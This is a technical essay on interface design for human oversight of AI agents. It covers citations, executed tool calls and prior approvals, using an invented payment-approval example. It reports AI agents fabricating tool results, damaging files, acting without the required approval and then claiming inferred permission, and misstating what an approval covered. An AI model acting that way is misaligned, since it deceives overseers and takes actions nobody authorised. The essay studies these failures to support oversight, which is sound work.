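Quote-Tuning raised the average score of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, from 34.9% to 54.5%. The method is of little use to the procurement officer, whose contract was presumably never in any model's training data. The score also rises with shared wording, even when the meaning changes. For example, "Price increases require the buyer's prior written consent" would score about 55% against clause 7.2, although it omits the clause's threshold.

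Deterministic quoting appeared in the same year, and model providers have since built related functions into their products. Anthropic's Citations API returns an answer with the character positions of the cited passages in the source documents (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*). Match rates of 96.5% and above in the cancer-trial test suggest that current models also copy well without such functions, though a short abstract is easier to copy from than a long contract. Making sure that the quoted passage supports the sentence next to it is now the harder problem.

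### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually use two numbers to measure how well citations support a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose citations adequately support them.

Take an invented four-sentence answer about the payment:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? |
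|---|---|---|
| The invoice rose from 42,000 to 48,200 euros. | E12 and E140 | Yes, one amount from each |
| The department head approved 42,000 euros. | E88 | Yes |
| The contract allows moderate price increases without consent. | E31, clause 7.2 | No |
| The supplier's bank account has changed. | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. All four sentences need a citation and two have adequate support, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent deleted the citation to clause 7.2, precision would rise to 3/3 and recall would stay at 0.5, but the officer would lose the only way to find the threshold.

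The results also depend on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a model as the judge and counts a passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence. Clause 7.2 is about price increases and consent, so a lenient judge might accept it as a citation for the "moderate" sentence and report a precision of 1. Someone also has to decide which sentences need a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a model decide this before it counts mistakes. Neither precision nor recall would show that the four sentences omit the failed search for consent at E197.

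Published measurements of citation quality vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search on DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 demanding research tasks. The paper also reports that the best system scored only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a benchmark based on real user requests.

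Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions and found even lower figures. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Newer models have since replaced most of these and may do better.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement between studies. Onweller and colleagues gave no credit when the judge model was uncertain, and they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A system that puts one link after a paragraph of five claims therefore risks five failures. That is harsh, but a reader might also assume that the link covers the whole paragraph.

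Their most relevant result for an agent with a long record is that the share of supported facts fell when models were allowed to search more. As they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, more than 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. An officer who only checked whether a few links opened would not notice that the facts were unsupported.

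*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses "citation recall" in a different sense from the one above, to mean the share of the correct sources that an agent cites. It reports this separately from the share of cited claims that their sources support. In its tests, presenting the retrieved sources differently to a small model raised the share of supported claims from 0.45 to 0.58, but recall stayed near 0.40 because the search step had not found the other sources. In the payment example, an agent would fail in the same way if it quoted both invoices accurately but never opened the contract.

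### Exact quotations that mislead

Suppose clause 7.1 of the contract reads, "The supplier may adjust its prices once per calendar year." The agent could select that clause to justify the increase, software would copy it exactly, and the officer might release the money. GopherCite's developers saw their model pick misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources.

In this case the missing qualifier is in the next clause, so showing the neighbouring text would reveal it. Qualifiers in contracts are often much further away. A definitions section might exclude delivery charges from "price", or a separate amendment might replace the 5% with another figure. Showing more text around the quotation would not reveal an amendment in another file, so the interface also has to list the documents that modify the quoted contract.

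The version matters for similar reasons. If an earlier draft of clause 7.2 set the threshold at 15%, an exact quotation from that draft, with a working link, would make an increase of 14.8% look acceptable.

A further problem arises when the model forms its answer before it looks for a source. GopherCite did this by design. Menick and colleagues write the probability of an answer and its evidence, given a question *q* and documents *c*, as

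$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

The model generates the answer first, then a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer.

A quotation that the agent finds after reaching its conclusion can still be good evidence for the officer, because clause 7.2 has the same force however the agent found it. But the risk is that an agent that has already concluded the increase is fine, and then searches for a passage to cite, is likely to return clause 7.1. It would be better to ask the agent for every clause on price changes before asking for a conclusion.

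### Testing whether a passage is sufficient

Software can catch some mismatches without judging meaning. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a check that flags citations to nonexistent documents, and gene or pathway identifiers that appear in a sentence but not in the text it cites. A model reviews the same sentences in parallel, and a sentence fails if either check rejects it. The payment screen could check sums and account numbers the same way. It would catch a sentence that mentions 48,200 euros but cites the first invoice. It could not verify the word "moderate", which contains no number.

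Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a more general test. If a passage really is the basis for an answer, the same model should give the same answer when it sees only that passage. They gave models a question, its answer and a document with numbered sentences, and asked for the numbers of the sentences behind the answer. They then asked the question again with only those sentences. Each of five collections supplied 500 pairs of questions and documents, and one collection consisted of contracts:

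| Model | Answer reproduced, all five collections | Answer reproduced, contracts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 65% | 59% |
| gpt-4o | 74% | 71% |
| gemini-2-flash | 53% | 55% |

These models are old by now, and stronger ones may choose better. The result still matters for any display in which a model selects sentences by identifier and software copies them, because the models here did the same selection task. The copies would have been exact, but in a quarter to a half of cases the selected sentences would not have been enough for the model itself to reach the same answer.

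Lin and colleagues call a set of sentences *P* from a text *T* "verifiable provenance" for a question *Q* if the model *L* gives an equivalent answer from either:

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q)$$

The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every possible set would be hopeless, since a text with *n* sentences has 2ⁿ of them. Even deleting one sentence at a time from the full text took more than two hours per document in one collection. Their program, BLIP, speeds this up in two phases:

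1. **Pruning.** BLIP divides the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the model reproduces the answer. If that takes too long, it switches to a binary search for the smallest number of top-ranked blocks that is enough.
2. **Refinement.** BLIP deletes sentences from the remaining blocks and asks the question again after each deletion. A deletion stands only if the answer stays the same. For longer texts it deletes one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one when the answer changes. It stops when no sentence can go.

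For the payment, the text could be the two invoices and the contract, and the question could be "Does the supplier need the buyer's consent to charge 48,200 euros?" The answer is yes. BLIP should end with three items: the total on each invoice and clause 7.2. If either total is missing, the model cannot calculate 14.8%, and without the clause it has nothing to compare the percentage with. Those three items would make a good display, better than the clause alone.

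BLIP is designed so that the sentences it returns always reproduce the answer, and Lin and colleagues report that it costs about as much as the original question. Wang and colleagues recommend replaying whole agent runs with an item removed, and BLIP applies a similar method to single sentences.

Lin and colleagues point out that a passage can reproduce the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. If the model had wrongly answered no because of clause 7.1, BLIP would keep clause 7.1 and delete clause 7.2, because the model would still give the wrong answer without it. The officer would usefully see what the mistake was based on, but would not see clause 7.2, which corrects it. Showing the surrounding text therefore matters more for a minimal passage than for a longer one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, putting randomly chosen sentences from the document back around a minimal passage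 changed the answer in roughly 6% to 12% of trials, depending on the model.

A minimal passage can also match the answer by coincidence. For a question about a paper's year of publication, one minimal passage was a reference-list entry for a different paper published the same year. BLIP can return several alternative passages so that a person can reject one like that. The method is also weak on averages and negative findings. The number 3 alone is a minimal passage for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. No sentence in the files states that written consent is missing, so the evidence for that has to be the search at E197.

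### Opening the original

A quotation should lead back to its source in one click. For that, the interface needs a source anchor, a pointer to the exact place in a stored version of the document. An anchor for clause 7.2 might look like this:

```
document:    supply contract, version 3
read at:     E31
file hash:   9f2c...41ab
text hash:   d07e...c385
clause:      7.2
characters:  18,204 to 18,269
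text:        "Price increases above 5% require the buyer's
              prior written consent"
before:      "The supplier may adjust its prices once per
              calendar year."
after:       "Consent covers only the invoice that it names."
```

The character positions locate the clause in this version of the contract, but inserting a word earlier in the text would make them wrong. The anchor therefore also stores the clause and the text around it, so that software can find the clause again in a later version or report that the wording has changed. The surrounding text is also worth reading. If the officer later found a written consent, they would know from the sentence after the clause to check which invoice the consent named.

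Clicking should open the contract at clause 7.2, with the clause highlighted and the rest of the page visible. If there is an original page image, clicking should open that, because the model usually works from extracted text. For example, Ive and colleagues converted PDF guidelines to text with a standard tool and cleaned up the result by hand. If a conversion turned "5%" into "50%", the quotation would match the extracted text exactly but misstate the contract, and only the page image would show the mistake.

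The hashes are fingerprints like those that link entries in a tamper-evident log. Software computes one from the file's contents when the agent reads it and again when the officer opens it. If the two match, the file has not changed in between, assuming nobody could alter the stored hash. The anchor has one hash for the file and one for the extracted text, since either could change without the other. Neither hash shows that version 3 was the right contract to read or that it is still in force.

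The officer may therefore need both the stored copy that the agent read and the live document that applies today. The stored copy is the better default for checking the agent's reasoning, but the decision may depend on the live one. Just before the officer decides, software can, without using a model, fetch the live contract, compare its hash with the stored hash and display a notice if they differ.

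With web pages, the difference between the two copies is easier to miss. Onweller and colleagues' link test catches pages that have disappeared, moved behind a paywall or blocked access, but a page whose owner has rewritten it would pass. If the agent had confirmed the bank account on the supplier's website, a link would take the officer to the current page, which the supplier or an intruder may have changed since, and only a stored copy would preserve what the agent saw.

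Stored copies need access controls because the agent's account may be able to open the whole contract archive, while the officer may be allowed to see only one department's contracts. Without them, anyone with access to the payment screen could read documents they couldn't open in the archive. Each copy should carry the same permissions as the original, and software should check them before showing either a quotation or the full document. An officer without permission should still see that the proposal depends on a contract, which version was used, and who can open it. This information is a poor basis for releasing 48,200 euros, but it lets the officer know whom to ask.

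Sometimes an organisation has to hide part of a document, such as an employee's home address or a full account number. Software should remove these details by fixed rules and leave a visible mark where text is missing. If a model rewrote the passage to leave them out, the result would no longer be a quotation. The rules also have to preserve whatever the decision depends on. Masking both bank accounts completely would hide the change of account, whereas leaving the last three digits lets the officer compare 204 with 771. A redacted copy has a different hash from the original, so the record needs both hashes and a note of which rule produced the redacted version. If the organisation later has to delete the original, the original's hash can still confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches it, but nobody can recover the text of clause 7.2 from the hash.

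## Showing tool calls as they were executed

Quotations show the officer what the agent read. To decide on the payment, the officer also needs to see the tool calls, which show what the agent did, such as which account number it entered and where it looked for the supplier's consent.

For each call, a display needs seven fields from the event recorder. The table fills them in for the payment proposal, E214, with some further invented details:

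| Field | Value for E214 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Payment form, "create draft" | What kind of action was this? |
| Executed arguments | 48,200 euros, account ending 771 | What exactly did the tool receive? |
| Target | Live payment system | Did it act on real data or a test copy? |
| Time | 6 October, 14:32 | Did it come after the latest invoice and approval? |
| Status | Completed | Did the call run to the end? |
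| Result | Draft saved, awaiting release | What came back? |
| Side effects | Supplier's default account changed from 204 to 771 | What else changed? |

The last field is the hardest to fill, because tools often return only their main result. Software would have to compare the supplier's entry before and after the call to find the changed default. Holding the payment would not reverse that change, and the next payment to this supplier would also go to the account ending 771.

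### Requested and executed calls

The interface should show the arguments the tool received, which can differ from the ones the model wrote. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had software change one argument after the model wrote the call but before the tool ran, and logged both versions. In 157 of the tasks that the change spoiled, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those the model's original request had been correct. A display built from the model's requests would have hidden the error in those 152 tasks. In ordinary use, a wrapper that fills in a default or converts a currency could cause the same mismatch.

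Agents sometimes report results for tool calls that never ran. Gurram measured how often 13 agents reported a tool's result when there was no tool output. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

Much of this came from the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer together, then ended the run without executing the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool. With a different interface, Qwen2.5-14B's share of runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how these models behave in other settings, but the runs show why a display should not treat a request in the model's text as an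 executed call. If the recorder has no record of the requested call being executed, the screen should show "requested, not run".

### Raw command, template or description

There are three ways to put an executed call into words. For E214 they might look like this:

```
Raw call:       create_draft(payee="S-1093", amount=48200.00,
                cur="EUR", acct="...771", cc="4410")
Template:       Created a payment draft: 48,200.00 euros to the
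                account ending 771. Not yet paid.
Model-written:  Prepared the supplier's payment in line with the
                revised invoice.
```

The raw call is exact, but a procurement officer may not know that "cc" means cost centre. Commands from coding agents can be much harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file again.

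A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that software fills from recorded fields. The result can't contain an invented value, but it omits any field the template's author didn't include, such as the cost centre here. Somebody also has to write a template for each tool. Templates work well for a payment form but badly for a shell, the text interface through which an agent can run almost any program. A sentence like "Ran a shell command" is accurate but doesn't tell the reader what the agent did.

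Templates could describe tool calls by consequences that people already understand, using verbs such as "spend", "send" and "delete". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions under everyday actions like these for people without a software background.

A model can describe any command in plain language, but the description is generated text and has the same weaknesses as the agent's self-report. The description above omits the account number and adds a judgement ("in line with"). *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. For most tools, a template with the raw call one click away seems the best default. A model-written description is useful where no template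 fits, provided the screen labels it as model-written.

### The effect as well as the call

A reader who sees the exact command may still learn almost nothing about what it will do. `python3 setup.py` runs the program in the file `setup.py`, and developers routinely type it to install software, but its effects depend entirely on what the file contains. Approving it can authorise the script to delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, and neither action appears in the command.

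*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer who receives such a request has to judge both its consequences and whether it fits the delegated task. The developer cannot make either judgement from the words `python3 setup.py` alone.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to files. Some reports fall into both groups. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its labels. People mostly report things that went wrong, so the counts can't show what share of approvals fail.

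Filters that look for dangerous commands have the same weakness as human reviewers. An agent that cannot use `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, can delete it with a line of Python instead. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that observes what happens to the files, whatever command caused it. It works like this:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores any changes separately from the user's real files.
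2. YoloFS lists the files that the command added, changed, deleted or renamed, and the agent can return to an earlier state.
3. At the end, the user sees the net changes, along with any file access that YoloFS blocked.
4. The user accepts the changes or discards them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a protected file. It also keeps changes the agent abandoned. For example, its history would still contain a file that the agent created and then deleted, which a list of net changes would omit.

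The test used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the eleventh. When given YoloFS's list of changes, it detected and reversed the damage in eight projects and accepted the changes in the other three. In one, an installation script had overwritten the project's settings, and the agent treated this as normal.

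YoloFS still held those changes back for the user to review. But no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have rejected them. The test is good evidence that a list of effects contains information the command lacks, at least for a model.

A payment draft works a little like YoloFS's stored changes, because no money moves until the officer releases it. In this example, however, the change to the supplier's default account takes effect without waiting for the officer. The display should therefore separate effects that are waiting for the officer from those that have already happened.

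### Valid arguments with wrong values

A call can run without errors and still be wrong. The payment form accepts the account number ending 771 because it has the right length and format. A green "completed" next to E214 shows only that the call ran without errors.

Gurram's experiment also measured how much harm one changed argument can do. It used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and paired each run containing a changed argument with a normal run of the same task. The changed value was valid but wrong, such as Manchester instead of London or one patient's identifier instead of another's. A separate program checked the calls and the answer against the correct results.

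Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. The result is more informative for the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed its format check. The agents solved 277 of these tasks in the normal run, but failed 186 of those 277 (67.1%) when the argument was wrong.

Some of those 186 failures may not have come from the altered argument. Agents vary from run to run, and 18 of the 99 tasks that failed without the alteration succeeded with it. The models are also old, and the harness did not specify which arguments each tool took, so a current agent might detect more often that it had received Manchester's weather.

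Monitoring for tool errors did not help detect wrong arguments in tool calls. A monitor that stopped a run after repeated errors stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. To catch a wrong argument, someone has to compare it with the request or document it should have come from.

### Where each argument came from

The display can make that comparison easier by listing the source of every argument. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sort argument values by how they relate to the text before the call. A value may appear in the part that a judge can see, or only in a part that software has cut. It may be a reformatted version of earlier text, or a default from the tool's specification. If none of these fits, it has no source that matching rules can find. Suppose the call at E214 had these five arguments:

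| Argument | Value sent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 48,200.00 | Copied from the revised invoice, E140 |
| Account | ending 771 | Copied from the revised invoice, E140 |
| Due date | 2026-10-31 | Reformatted from "31 October 2026", E140 |
| Currency | EUR | Default of the payment form |
| Cost centre | 4410 | No source found |

A cost centre marked "No source found" may still be correct, since the model could have worked it out from the contract, but the officer knows to check it.

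Software can fill in much of the last column. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure that tries these rules in order:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered or a trusted constant, use that as the source.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, use that field.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, combine their sources.
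4. If the source is ambiguous and the argument carries authority, mark it as low trust.
5. Otherwise ask a model to classify it, and choose a cautious label if the model is unsure.

An account number would presumably carry authority because it determines who gets the money. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws the same information as a graph, with an arrow to each call from the user's prompt or the earlier calls that supplied its arguments. If a source pointer leads to no recorded event, the system marks the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value. If the agent had followed a link in an incoming email to the revised invoice, the count for the account number would be two, one for the email and one for the invoice.

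Long results cause problems because they are often shortened before they are displayed or passed to a model. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, an agent had to look up a rental car using an identifier from a search result. The result was 8,560 characters long, and the identifier began at character 2,946. The four models judging the call received only the first 1,000 characters, and all four rejected the correct identifier.

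Across all such tasks, Ma and colleagues adjusted each of seven judges so that it accepted 80% of correct arguments overall. The judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source was missing from their view than when they could see it. In another test, where the correct source lay beyond the cut but a wrong value remained visible, all four judges tested tended to score the wrong value higher. People may not behave like these models, but an officer who sees only the start of a long result is missing the same information.

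Showing where a value occurs can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong one. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong arguments that appeared somewhere in the history and gave four judges the text around each occurrence. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest accepted two. The label "Copied from the revised invoice" would be accurate even if the invoice were forged, so the officer also needs to see the account number in the approval, which ends in 204.

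Ma and colleagues address this by having a separate model read the whole history without seeing the proposed value. The model predicts the value and records where it came from. With this note, the judges' AUROC in the test with the hidden source rose from between 0.40 and 0.49 to at least 0.98. For the payment, such a model might predict the account ending 204 or the one ending 771. Its answer would be an inference, but a mismatch with the executed call would be a good reason to open both documents.

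### Failed, partial and repeated calls

A template for successful calls can become false when something goes wrong, so the wording has to depend on the recorded outcome:

| Outcome | Misleading display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Searched the mailbox | Mailbox search failed: timed out |
| Partial | Searched the mailboxes | Searched 3 of 4 mailboxes; access denied to the fourth |
| Empty | No entry | Searched, nothing found |
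| Truncated | Read the contract | Agent received 12 of 30 pages |
| Repeated | Only the final attempt | Tried 5 times: 4 failed, the last succeeded |

The interface may shorten a tool result to save space, which an "open full result" button solves. The harness may also have shortened the result before passing it to the model, in which case the officer needs to know what was left out. Ma and colleagues mention a tool in OpenAI's software for building agents that shortens older results longer than 500 characters. The record therefore needs both the full result and the version the model received.

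Grouping repeated calls saves space but is safe only when the calls are alike. Five attempts to open the same contract can share a line, but two successful calls to the payment form need separate lines because they may have created two drafts. Changed arguments also matter. If the form had rejected the account ending 204 before accepting the one ending 771, the rejected call would probably be the more useful one to see.

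### Branching runs in VibeTrace

A list of calls becomes hard to follow when an agent splits its work among helper agents or goes back and tries another route. Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace, built for the open-source coding agent OpenCode, shows such runs as a branching diagram.

Each action is a node with an icon for its type, and arrows show how one action led to another. Failed actions are red. Hovering over a node shows the arguments, the output and the resulting state. The user can return to an earlier node and start a new branch with different instructions, while the old branch stays visible for comparison.

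In one case, a user had asked an agent to compare two interface designs and present the comparison as a web page. The diagram split into two branches, and the second contained three red nodes, which the user opened in turn. One showed a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no lasting harm because later searches worked. The other two showed a shell command that was too long and a call to a tool the agent did not have. Both of these failures occurred because the agent had no permission to write files, which also meant it never produced the page. The user learned the cause from a summary in the final node, presumably written by the agent.

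Yan and colleagues compared the diagram with OpenCode's ordinary text log in a study with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done or why it failed, five with each display. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 99.7 with the log. In a separate study, eight expert users gave the whole system an average score of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

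The improvement is large, but the researchers were testing their own design with questions they wrote themselves. They also tested whether participants understood a run, which is easier to score than participants' decisions about whether to accept its outcome.

VibeTrace's diagram suits debugging better than approvals. A node's size shows how long an action took, and its opacity shows how much text the model processed. E197 ran without an error, so it would not be red. If it was also quick and returned no text, it would probably be one of the smallest and faintest nodes.

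### E197: searched, nothing found

An empty search needs its own design. For E197, the entry could look like this:

```
SEARCHED, NOTHING FOUND                                    E197
Query:             "consent" AND "price increase" AND "48,200"
Places searched:   procurement mailbox, contract archive
Dates covered:     1 January to 6 October
Completed:         yes, in both places
Results:           0
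Not searched:      department head's mailbox (no access)
```

The officer can see from the query that the search was narrow and would miss an email that read "We agree to the new price". The places searched matter just as much, since the consent could be in the department head's mailbox. Software can fill in the last line only if the company keeps a list of where such consents are usually stored.

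A search can also return zero results because it was broken, for instance if a mailbox was not yet indexed. The officer can check this quickly by searching the same places for a document known to be there, such as the revised invoice. If that search also returns nothing, the officer should not rely on E197.

The screen can show these details only if the recorder stored them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for recording AI operations, requires a search record to include the type of error if the search failed, and an identifier for the data source if there is one. The query and the retrieved documents are optional, and a recorder stores them only if someone has turned that on. With only the required fields, E197 might show only that a search ran.

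The company therefore has to switch on both fields before the agent starts work. The recorder should explicitly record when a search returns zero results, because a missing list could mean that the results weren't recorded. OpenTelemetry warns that queries can contain sensitive information. A search for consent might include an employee's name, so the query needs the same access controls as the documents it was meant to find.

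## Showing prior approvals and what they covered

A prior approval is a person's recorded earlier decision to permit a stated action within stated limits. It helps the officer only if the screen shows those limits with it. For example, the agent's summary of the payment begins, "Approved by the department head," but the approval at E88 was for a smaller sum and a different account.

### What an approval record has to hold

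Whoever reads E88 later was not there when the department head clicked, and needs enough detail to work out what the click permitted. With some further invented details, the record could look like this:

| Field | Value for E88 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Department head, from a personal staff account | Who decided? |
| Authority | May approve single payments up to 45,000 euros | Could this person permit it? |
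| Action and target | Pay supplier S-1093, account ending 204 | What may happen, and to whom? |
| Amount | Exactly 42,000.00 euros | How much? |
| Version displayed | First invoice (E12) and the text of the approval screen | What did the approver see? |
| Conditions | None | Did anything have to happen first? |
| Time | 2 October, 10:05 | What could the approver have known? |
| Expiry | 31 October, or after one payment | Is it still valid? |
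| Withdrawal | None found, checked 6 October, 15:10 | Has anyone taken it back? |

The authority row depends on the company's spending rules as they stood on 2 October. Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, recommends storing the policy version with each decision. It also recommends that separate policy software, rather than the model's own reasoning, determine whether an action is allowed and record that decision. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, asks for a record of the version of the transaction that the person saw and the limits of the agent's authority. Both are opinion pieces without data.

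The version shown to the approver matters because it can leave out or soften a term they would have objected to. The approver may also have changed the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval prompts that offer "approve, edit, reject" instead of a plain yes or no. If the department head had cut the sum to 40,000 euros before approving, a record with only the agent's request and the word "approved" would overstate the permission by 2,000 euros.

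### Four kinds of approval behind one green mark

A green "approved" can stand for quite different permissions:

| Kind | Example | What it permits | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off approval | The department head approves this 42,000-euro payment | One action with fixed values | After use, or at expiry |
| Session permission | The officer lets the agent search the contract archive for this task | Any number of searches | When the session closes |
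| Standing policy | Invoices under 500 euros that match an order need no approval | Every payment that meets the conditions | When someone changes the policy |
| Delegated authority | A deputy may approve payments up to 10,000 euros during the department head's leave | Decisions by another person, within limits | When the leave ends or the department head withdraws it |

A one-off approval means somebody looked at the particular payment, whereas possibly nobody looked at a payment approved under a standing policy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that has both kinds of approval. Its agent may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking, but the user has to confirm every workflow that the agent submits to run. If the log marked both kinds of action as "approved", a reader couldn't tell which ones a person had seen.

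The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, similarly allows two kinds of approval. The user can approve a specific purchase, or approve a set of constraints and let the agent put together a purchase that fits them and approve it on the user's behalf. In both cases, the systems that verify the purchase receive a record of a specific purchase, so a screen built from that record also has to show whether the user saw the purchase or only set the constraints.

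Delegated authority passes through a chain of people or agents, and each can have their own limits. A draft protocol posted with the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, allows each handover to narrow the authority (in scope, spending or time, for example) but never to widen it. Under the draft, withdrawing authority also cancels any authority delegated from it. To check a deputy's approval, the officer would need to see the chain back to the department head.

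These approvals are separate from the agent's technical access. The agent could create the draft at E214 because it has access to the payment form, but that doesn't mean anyone asked for a payment of 48,200 euros. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what the agent may do from what the user asked for.

### Where agents' permissions come from

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. It examines how the user states a permission, how software turns it into an internal rule, and how software enforces the rule.

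Six of the systems let users write permissions in plain language. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", and one accepts program code. Five predict the rule from the user's request or other context instead of asking the user. Twelve enforce their rules predictably, either with ordinary software or by asking the user. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that combined predictable enforcement with formally defined rules and little work for the user, and found none.

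The middle step deserves the most attention in an approval display because a model may have written the rule. Suppose the officer once typed "pay routine invoices" and a model turned this into "payments up to 50,000 euros to known suppliers". E214 would satisfy that rule. The display should show the officer's words next to the rule and state that a model wrote the rule, since the model inferred the 50,000 euro limit.

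Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the call appeared in the browser's log as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

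An unsent draft does little harm, and the prompt had presumably asked for one. But no person gave the approval that the setting implied, so a display that repeated the reply as "approved by the user" would have been false. The reply is also a self-report, which makes it weak evidence even of why the draft went through.

When an agent reports an approval, software should check the record for an approval event from a person's account. If it finds none, the screen can show "Agent reports an approval; none found in the record". If a standing policy or another model allowed the action, the screen should name that policy or model.

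Session permissions were also unreliable in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session that had permission to delete files still had it when the user reopened that session. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission inside the app. All five products are closed-source and such products change quickly, so these findings describe only what could be observed from outside at one point in 2026.

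### Comparing E214 with E88

Once software has found an approval, it can compare it with the pending action one field at a time:

1. It takes the pending values from the executed tool call and the approved values from the approval event. It takes neither from the agent's summary.
2. For each field, it tests whether the pending value is one that the approval permits.
3. It marks the field as a match, a difference or an unknown.
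4. If there are several approvals, it compares each one separately. An approval for the amount and another for the account don't add up to an approval of that amount to that account.

Let $A_f$ be the set of values that the approval permits for field $f$, and $p_f$ the value in the pending action. Then

$$
\text{result}(f) =
\begin{cases}
\text{unknown} & \text{if } A_f \text{ or } p_f \text{ is not recorded} \\
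\text{match} & \text{if } p_f \in A_f \\
\text{difference} & \text{if } p_f \notin A_f
\end{cases}
$$

For a one-off approval, $A_f$ usually has a single member, such as 42,000 euros. For a standing policy, it can be a range, such as everything below 500 euros. The approval covers the action only if every relevant field matches, so a single difference rules it out. If some relevant fields are unknown and none differ, the record doesn't settle whether the approval covers the action, and the screen shouldn't show a green mark.

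Here is the result for the payment, as the officer could see it:

**Approval E88 does not cover this payment.**

| Field | Approved (E88) | Proposed (E214) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | S-1093 | S-1093 | Match |
| Amount | 42,000.00 euros | 48,200.00 euros | Different: 6,200 euros more (+14.8%) |
| Account | Ending 204 | Ending 771 | Different |
| Invoice | First invoice | Revised invoice, dated 5 October | Different: issued after the approval of 2 October |
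| Approver's limit | 45,000 euros | 48,200 euros | Over the limit |
| Cost centre | Not recorded | 4410 | Unknown |
| Supplier's default account | No change approved | Changed from 204 to 771 | No approval found |

Every entry comes from a recorded field or from simple arithmetic, so no model has to write any of it. The invoice row uses the date on the revised invoice because the order of events doesn't show when the supplier sent it. E140 comes after E88 in the record, which means the agent read the revised invoice after the approval, but the supplier could have sent it before then.

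The row on the approver's limit also affects what the officer does next. Asking the department head again wouldn't be enough, because a payment of 48,200 euros needs approval from someone with a higher limit. Consent to the price increase is separate, and E197 found none.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

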